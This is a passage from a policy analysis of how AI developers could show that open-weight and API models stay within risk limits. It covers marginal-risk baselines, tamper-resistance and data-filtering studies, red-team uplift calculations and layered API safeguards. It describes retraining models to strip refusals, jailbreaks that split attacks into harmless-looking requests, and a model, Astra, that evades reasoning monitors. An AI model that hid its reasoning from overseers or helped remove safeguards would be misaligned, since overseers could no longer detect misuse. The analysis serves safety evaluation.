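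They also list the conditions under which weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker than either alone. It is even harder to argue that weaker safeguards add no risk of accidents. If one model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms a new group of users.

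The argument also depends on how the rival released its model. A rival that serves its model through an API might fix its safeguards within a week, and any company that had lowered its safeguards in response would then have the riskiest model on the market. An open-weight rival can't repair its release, so the comparison stays valid for longer. But an open-weight developer that relies on a comparison with an API model takes the greatest risk, because it can't reverse its release if the API developer improves its safeguards.

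### How fast the baseline moves

Leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, at least in hacking. In its July 2026 analysis, AISI compared each open model with the earlier closed model whose test results it matched, and counted the months between their releases. It estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

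AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

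The estimate covers only cyber skills, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart suggests that open models didn't match them immediately. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block these tasks.

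A regulator that used the best downloadable model as its baseline would therefore be accepting roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had half a year earlier, without the safeguards. The baseline would rise shortly after the frontier did, without any official deciding that the new level was acceptable. If an open model overtakes a closed one about half a year after the closed model's release, the closed model's developer could then use the exemption in Commitment 6 to argue that it no longer has to guard the weights.

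Two equally capable models can also pose different risks if one costs less to use. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised price. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. A comparison of capabilities alone would have missed this difference and found that V4-Pro added almost no risk.

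### How small increases add up

The kind of drift that medical-device rules allow could happen faster with AI. Suppose each release may add up to 10% to the risk of the last accepted model. After seven releases that each add the full 10%, the risk would be about 1.95 times the original (1.1⁷). Three contenders for the best open-weight model (DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) appeared within about four months in 2026, so seven such releases might take only a year.

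Stating the allowance in absolute terms slows the growth of risk but doesn't stop it. If the original risk is 100 units and each release may add 10 units to the last, the total could reach 170 after seven releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release by the developer's previous one. Williams and colleagues write that standards could drop suddenly if one company were careless and the others lowered their safeguards to match.

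Marginal risk can also look small because the total risk is already very high. In a forum discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant imagined three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If that is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer causes one is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% with only two developers. Each could truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points, and a regulator who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

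The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. If every model has to stay within 10% of the same original level, the seventh release is limited to 110 units, just as the first was. But once someone has published a model at 150 units, blocking a new one at 150 may protect nobody, as Kapoor and colleagues argue. The regulator could allow a narrow exception if the developer shows that attackers already know about the older model, can use it as cheaply and easily as the new one, and would gain nothing from having both. To prevent drift, the exception should leave the official baseline unchanged, so that the next developer has to make the same case from the beginning.

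A fixed baseline still doesn't limit the total risk from many models, each of which may be acceptable alone, but a cumulative cap would. For instance, a regulator might decide that all AI models together may cause no more than ten extra successful attacks a year, and count each release against that limit. Someone outside the companies would have to keep the count, since no developer knows enough about its rivals' models. The regulator would also have to decide how to divide the cap among companies, because the first to release could otherwise use all of it. API developers could reduce their share by improving their safeguards or withdrawing a model, but an open-weight release would count against the cap for as long as people kept copies, unless society's defences improved.

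Defences and methods of attack both change, so a regulator needs to review any baseline periodically. The review should begin with the total risk, because simply adopting the latest models as the new baseline every two years would repeat the drift in larger steps. Tse and colleagues propose triggers for new evaluations after release, which would let a regulator act on a sudden change without waiting for the next scheduled review.

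Marginal risk is more useful for deciding how closely to examine a release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for any open-weight model that is more capable than the best closed models. A model that is clearly less capable than several downloadable ones could get a lighter check. If that check revealed an unexpected ability, the regulator could still require a full assessment against the fixed limit before the developer published the weights.

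## How can an open-weight developer show that the target is met?

An open-weight developer must show that its model would stay within the risk limit even after other people change it. Tests of the published version can't show this, because anyone can retrain a copy and pass it on. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), Casper reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, hosted about 7,000 that people had retrained specifically to remove their safeguards. The developer therefore needs to assess the most harmful version that a capable outsider could make from the weights.

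Developers usually show that the target is met by simulating an attack on their own model before release. The developer retrains the model to be as dangerous as possible, keeps the result private and measures what it can do. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests, which only send prompts to a model, give a lower bound on its worst behaviour, while simulated tampering comes closer to the upper bound. A simulated attack shows only what one team managed with the methods available at the time, so the developer still needs a safety margin.

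### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The best-documented example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, which OpenAI also tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be nowhere near a dangerous level.

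The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The team simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than what most attackers have. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as skilled as possible in each field.

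The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. On one set of long-form biology questions, the model that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version retrained for biology outscored human experts. A regulator who tested only the published model would not have learned how well it could perform after retraining.

To judge whether the retrained models were too dangerous, the team compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already decided that o3 fell below its "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The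 retrained model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3.

The team also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four in biology, mostly by small margins. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. The team didn't retrain the other three models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overstated the risk added by gpt-oss.

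OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, and that OpenAI's process for judging risk also considers likely attackers and the available safeguards.

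The answer to the first question is much more useful for an outcome-based standard because it would hold even if no other open model existed. The second is a marginal-risk argument and depends on the choice of baseline. But the first answer also depends on a comparison with o3, a closed model whose risk OpenAI had assessed itself. If that assessment was wrong, OpenAI may also have been wrong about gpt-oss.

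METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method OpenAI used to test whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss to the High level. It didn't fully assess the model's abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. An equivalence standard would need someone to do both. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and the model's internal states, because tampering involves changing the model directly.

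These tests measured how well a model answers questions and solves exercises, not uplift, so someone still has to judge what the scores mean for a real attack. Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Wallace and colleagues write that a poor result on their cybersecurity tests strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need for an attack, while a good result doesn't prove that it could succeed. A developer can therefore use such tests to argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, even after retraining.

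OpenAI could make that argument in August 2025, but it gets harder to make as open models improve. If a retrained model scores well on tests of dangerous skills, its developer can't show that it is harmless by pointing to missing skills. The developer has to remove the dangerous skills in a way that attackers can't easily reverse, or keep the weights private.

### Early attempts to make safeguards last

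Researchers have tried for several years to build safeguards that survive retraining, a property called tamper resistance. In 2023 Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which were meant to be hard to adapt for harmful uses. In August 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks so that its safeguards better withstand real ones.

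Four months later, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues questioned how researchers were testing such defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qi's team and another group found that TAR resisted retraining poorly. It also made the models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues cite the same critique as evidence that results depend heavily on the exact settings of an attack, and that a defence can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another.

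Tamper resistance is hard for a developer to use as proof that it meets the target. If its testers fail to break a safeguard, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have chosen the wrong settings for their attacks. They can't try every combination of settings because each attempt takes computing time. Most research has also looked only at retraining, although people can change a model in other ways, such as merging it with another model or compressing it.

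Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best withstand several hundred training steps. A step is one update of the model's weights and can use many examples, so the different units may explain part of the gap. Researchers also measure attacks in words of text, computing power or effort. A regulator would need all developers to report resistance in the same unit, and the most useful might be the cost of the attack.

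### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). One model was trained on the unfiltered data for comparison.

For the other models, software searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed all of these documents, which made up about 8% of all documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one. In the final phase, a weaker filter used a second program to put harmless documents back, which reduced the share removed to about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

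The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also used a second format in which the model never saw the four answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

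Next the team tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on up to 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, more than in any comparable study that the team found. The models still showed substantial resistance, and withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

The filtered models also passed a milder test, retraining on harmless text from Wikipedia. This matters for ordinary users because companies often retrain open models on their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken safeguards. The filtered models learned nothing new about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking, a rival technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working under the same retraining.

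Deep Ignorance is the best evidence so far that an open-weight developer can build in a lasting safeguard. But its attacker was much weaker than the one in OpenAI's study. The retraining took about 34 processor-hours on high-end hardware. Even at a high estimate of $10 per processor-hour, that would cost $340, while OpenAI assumed a budget nearly 3,000 times as large. Casper and colleagues warn that attacks of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder attackers, or whether attackers would find it hard to collect the training data.

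They also state that with enough data and training, people can undo the safeguards of any model. An outcome-based rule that covered every possible modification would be impossible to meet for any model that retraining could make dangerous. The sample rule in the first section is more realistic because it covers versions that people without specialist training could obtain, but it would still have to specify how much money and skill the person making those versions has.

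### When the answer is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model and, with each question, gave their models the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no defence the team tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

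How much this matters depends on what attackers need from a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little if an attacker can find the information with a search tool and read it without help. But working through a long project with dozens of papers is much harder than finding an answer in a single paragraph. Human experts are better than novices at searching for technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse assistant even with a web browser. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

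A developer that relies on filtering should test its model with the tools an attacker would have. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training it to use a web browser for the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested memory and reading comprehension separately, so their study doesn't show how much the filtered models would help someone with a real project. Their questions were also only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

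Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for dangerous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Halving a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, which may explain why the result differs from that of Deep Ignorance.

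Model size may also affect how well filtering works. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the models in Deep Ignorance, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't train to compete with the best models of their size. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters. They also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviour such as producing toxic text.

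A statement that a developer filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. Developers often don't say how much they removed. In theory, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it left certain data out without revealing the rest, but the calculations currently take too much computing power for large models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code so that others could repeat their attacks. Few companies would publish their training data, but they could let an auditor attack the finished model, and the result would matter more under an outcome-based standard than the filter does.

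### One limit on harm, two limits on capability

Tse and colleagues wrote a framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI that describes how a developer might use such evidence to make a release decision. The developer uses four dimensions to judge how likely and how severe the harm from a model could be.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs and who oversees it | Anyone can run it anywhere, without central monitoring |
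| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without added safeguards | The developer must count what retraining could bring out |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can adapt the model too, but may be slower than attackers |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb.

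Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a model behind an API. This follows from applying the same limit on harm to both. In the first section's hypothetical case, the API model gave attackers 20 times as much uplift as the open-weight model but caused no more harm, because filters and bans stopped 95% of the people who tried to misuse it. A regulator that set the same capability limit for both models would accept 20 times as much harm from the open-weight one.

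A regulator could set the limit for open weights too low by counting the same danger twice. Suppose an API model may score up to 60 on a test of dangerous skills. The regulator sets the limit for open weights at 40, taking off 10 points because attackers could retrain the model and another 10 because nobody can monitor its users. If the developer retrains the model itself and reports the higher score, that score already accounts for retraining, so the limit should be 50. Tse and colleagues state their lower threshold in terms of the model as released, but they also want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from it. A standard would have to specify which version of the model each limit applies to.

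The fourth dimension, societal resilience, is hard for an open-weight developer to use. Under the framework, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the resilience of the society that receives it. An API developer can restrict its service in countries that aren't prepared for an attack, but published weights are available everywhere. If the harm can cross borders, as a pandemic would, an open-weight developer would have to consider the least prepared country, even if the developer's own government screens every order for synthetic DNA.

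The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and any modified versions.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take extra measures, so the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and assesses the model again.

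The framework's guidance for open-weight and API models differs most in the yellow zone. Developers can offer a yellow-zone API model to the public with identity checks and monitoring, but they should keep the weights of a yellow-zone open-weight model private until they can show that it belongs in the green zone. If an open-weight model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend measures for others to take, such as hosting platforms.

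Tse and colleagues don't set numerical boundaries between the zones. They recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI also helped write the framework that it would apply to its own models.

### Few developers have published this evidence

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing tests were designed for closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones. It proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches that account for those risks. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

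Casper and colleagues found much the same when they read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported tampering with its own model as a test, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but unreported tests count for little under a standard that requires the developer to prove it has met the target.

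One reason for the gap is that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, a problem Casper and colleagues note. Thorough tests can also be expensive. A simulated attack with a million-dollar budget might cost more than a small company spent on building its model.

Under the European legal principle of proportionality, a regulator shouldn't demand a burdensome test if an easier one is equally effective. Paskov and colleagues use the term differently. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that nobody can apply the legal principle without knowing which tests are equally effective, and asks researchers to report how informative and how burdensome their evaluations are. For example, researchers could retrain the same open-weight models with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million and see how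 much more danger the larger budgets reveal. If the cheapest retraining revealed nearly all the danger, a regulator could accept that test from small developers.

Even a light test should include some retraining. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little further training, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's abilities well above those its developer had advertised.

### Releasing a model in stages

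A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the context of use, so that the model becomes more widely available as the evidence improves.

The main recent example is GLM-5.3, whose staged release the first section described. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI chose this route because the model had both beneficial and harmful uses. They don't report what the company's safety evaluations found, or whether its security partners tested retrained versions. Their account shows that Z.AI released the model in careful stages, but it doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

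Later tests by others show why those results matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a report from 29 October 2026 that found GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The attacks worked on six releases because Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Other models may be able to do the same, and defenders can also use this ability to identify urgent fixes. But an assessment of GLM-5.3 against a risk limit for cyberattacks would have to address this ability.

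Mistral AI planned a similar sequence for Mistral Large 4, with an API preview in October 2026 and the weights later that month. Such a preview lasts a few weeks at most. That may be long enough to find common jailbreaks, but it leaves little time to investigate a worrying result, especially if customers already expect the weights on a certain date.

What a developer learns from a release stage depends on the access it gives users. Through an ordinary API, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and how often they get past its filters, but it learns little about what they could do with a retrained copy. Casper and colleagues discuss letting users retrain the model on the developer's own servers before the weights are published. The developer could then see what users train the model to do and how well it works, and could withdraw access if something went wrong. They suggest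 that a developer would usually not want to block harmful training data at this stage, because the aim is to observe realistic misuse. This would be risky with a highly capable model, so it would make sense to start with vetted testers.

Some methods lie between an API and full release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server, so nobody can run the whole model without the developer. However, users might reconstruct the missing part. Research on small models suggests that this is easy if the part on the server is small, and nobody yet knows how much harder it is for large models. The two parts also have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down.

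Staged release produces useful evidence only if the developer is prepared to stop. Before the first stage, the developer should state which results would lead it to keep the weights private, such as a retrained version that helps novices more than the limit allows. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the form of release changes, so a pass at the API stage shouldn't count as a pass for releasing the weights. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer should separately test the most harmful version that people could make from them, leaving enough time to act on the result.

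## How can API and on-premises developers show that the target is met?

A developer that serves its model through an API can meet a risk limit even if the model has dangerous abilities, as long as its safeguards stop enough of the people who try to misuse it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an argument of this kind a control safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In an inability safety case, the developer instead argues that the model is too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI argued that this was true of gpt-oss even after retraining it.

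An API developer can test nearly the same system its users will use, and can keep testing it after release. An on-premises supplier can test the system it ships, but the customer decides how to run it, so the supplier also needs evidence about the customer.

### How API safeguards work together

API developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a rough estimate of how often refusals fail. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. Through the API, with no added instructions, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. With the instructions that Anthropic's chat website adds, it did so 99.53% of the time, which cut harmful responses from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 210. Anthropic grades these tests strictly and ran them without its filters, so the figures don't measure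 how often real users get dangerous help.

Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block.

If a harmful request has a 10% chance of getting past the refusals and a 10% chance of getting past the filters, it has a 1% chance of getting past both only if the two fail independently. A jailbreak that disguises an attack as homework might get past both. The developer therefore has to test the safeguards together as well as separately.

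Bans matter because attackers can keep trying. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance of success with that account falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 30 accounts to make all 300 attempts. Identity checks make each new account harder to get.

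Monitoring can catch a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking questions, but only if the developer keeps records. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic will keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 or any later model that is at least as capable. Developers can also limit how long a new jailbreak stays useful by fixing it quickly.

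All the other layers depend on weight security, because anyone who stole the model could run it without filters, monitoring or bans. A developer that still has sole control of the weights can also cut off access completely. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive.

### From red-team hours to added harm

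A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its results are hard to compare with a risk limit, because a regulator who knows that a jailbreak took 40 hours to find still doesn't know how many attacks it would lead to. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team results into a risk estimate that can be compared with the limit.

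Their example concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer uses refusals, filters, identity checks and bans. It also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours.

The developer first measures how much time these safeguards cost an attacker:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
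2. Red-team members try to get answers to them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).
3. The developer plots, for each member, how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent evading safeguards.
4. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time to the first team's results whenever it would have banned someone.

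The developer tests bans separately because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks.

An "uplift model" then turns the lost time into harm. Let *r* be the number of requests an attacker has completed, *Q* the number they would complete per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the extra days they spend evading safeguards. The central equation is:

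p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an unprotected model after a given time, and p_post is the chance with a protected one. An attacker with the same answers has the same chance of success in both cases, but takes longer to get them if the model is protected.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and each gives up after 100 days. With an unprotected model, each would complete four requests a day. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds a quarter of a day per request, so an attacker spends half the time on evasion and does only 50 days' worth of work.

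| Situation | Requests completed in 100 days | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 400 | 5% | 5 |
| Model with safeguards | 200 | 2% | 2 |

The model adds four attacks a year without safeguards and one with them. Real attackers would differ in how long they persisted, so the full calculation averages over a range of times. It also multiplies the result by the expected damage from each success:

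Added harm = aD ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

In this formula, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, p_none is the chance of success without the model, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend.

The developer releases the model only if the estimate is below the limit, and keeps the red team working after release. If the estimate approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices needed time to complete an attack.

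### Which assumptions matter most

Red-teaming provides only one input to this calculation, the time spent on evasion. The other numbers come from expert judgement, supported in some cases by tests of the model's abilities. If 500 people a year attempted the attack instead of 100, the model would add five attacks instead of one, even with the same red-team results.

The result also depends on how long attackers are willing to spend. If they were willing to spend 200 days, they could get 100 days' work done despite the safeguards, and their chance of success would rise to 5%. If their chance without the model was 2%, the added harm would be three attacks a year. A developer that underestimated how long attackers would keep trying could therefore pass the test with safeguards that only delay them.

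The calculation can also produce a misleading negative number for added harm. If evasion took 90 of the 100 days, an attacker would have only ten days left to work and might do worse than someone without the model. A sensible attacker would stop using the model, so the developer should count the added harm as zero rather than claim that the model prevents attacks.

The example case covers one way of causing harm and assumes that the model adds unacceptable risk only by helping novices. If the model also helped professional teams, the developer would need another argument to cover them. The red team must be at least as skilled as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying its members for successful attacks and choosing people who don't own shares in the company, since shareholders could profit from a release.

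The simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to attempt an attack, which could easily be wrong. The one-month deadline would also be useless against harm that someone could cause within days or with a handful of requests. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem.

They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. They also call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". However, a developer that overestimates every number may restrict an AI model that is safe enough. A regulator could ask the developer to run the calculation with several plausible sets of numbers. If the AI model passed only with the most favourable set, the developer would have to improve either the safeguards or the evidence.

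### One model with different safeguards

An API developer can also apply different safeguards to the same model for different users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for the public, and its filters block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At release, the vetting programme for the life sciences already covered Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic planned to add it to the cybersecurity programme soon.

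Anthropic can also limit what a model is used for instead of who can use it. All its enterprise customers can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. The product scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, but doesn't give customers direct access to the model.

Much depends on Fable's filters, because with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 trials that used known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so it doesn't show that the model could break into an ordinary user's computer.

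When the filters flag a request to Fable, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The filters flagged requests consistently throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, and Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This marginal-risk argument doesn't establish that the risk from Opus 4.8 is acceptable, and it holds only for requests that the filters catch.

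Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours looking for requests that the filters miss. They sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps.

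Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. This is plausible, since the weaker model supplied the most dangerous steps, but giving that model the same tasks alone would test the claim directly. If it needed 20 hours alone and five with Fable, Fable would add risk even though all of Fable's answers were within Anthropic's rules.

Two other companies also found the filters hard to bypass. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on only two of 200 questions that were harmful or dual-use (having both harmless and harmful uses). Anthropic still doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

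These results are good evidence that Fable is hard to misuse, but they don't measure the added harm in attacks per year. For one person, 74 hours is less than two working weeks, while Clymer and colleagues would let some red-team members search for months. Calculating the added harm would also require estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would persist. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible", which a regulator could not compare with a numerical limit.

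Tests of Fable also reveal little about the vetted users of Mythos, who face fewer filters. Anthropic has to rely more on vetting these users and on how it responds if one breaks the rules. If the limit applies to the model as a whole, the developer has to add together the risks from both groups.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, released two days after the new Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

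*OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the public version of Astra reviews and repairs code but refuses to write code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI gave fuller access to a small group of testers first and planned to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same question can get a different answer depending on who asks it.

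OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds as well as new automated attacks, and reports that it is significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outcome-based standard also requires the new model's actual failure rate, because a comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how much risk remains. Halving the failure rate could mean going from 10% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%.

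Monitoring a model's written reasoning was also less reliable with Astra. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was mainly studying whether the model might misbehave on its own, but a developer that reads a model's reasoning to detect misuse would also have to allow for this weakness.

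### How API safeguards can fail

After a model's release, people keep looking for jailbreaks, in far greater numbers than any red team could employ. The developer's logs help, but they may not show a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards undetected. If the number of blocked requests falls, attackers may have given up or found a way through, and the developer needs to continue red-teaming to find out which.

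Customers who retrain a model through an API could also weaken its refusals, deliberately or by accident. The filters are separate programs and can stay in place, so the developer should test retrained versions behind the same filters. A safety case based only on tests of the standard model wouldn't cover the versions those customers use.

Theft of the weights would raise the risk sharply. In the first section's hypothetical case, the API model added one successful attack a year. If a thief published its weights, all 1,000 potential attackers could use it freely, and the model would add 20 attacks a year. Even a 1% chance of this happening at the start of the year would raise the expected number for that year from 1 to 1.19. After such a theft, the higher risk would continue in later years.

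A control safety case must therefore include evidence about security. OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of Astra and has isolated its internal systems more strictly. An outside team could test such measures by trying to break in, with the skills and budget that the EU Code sets out for external attackers.

### What changes on the customer's machines

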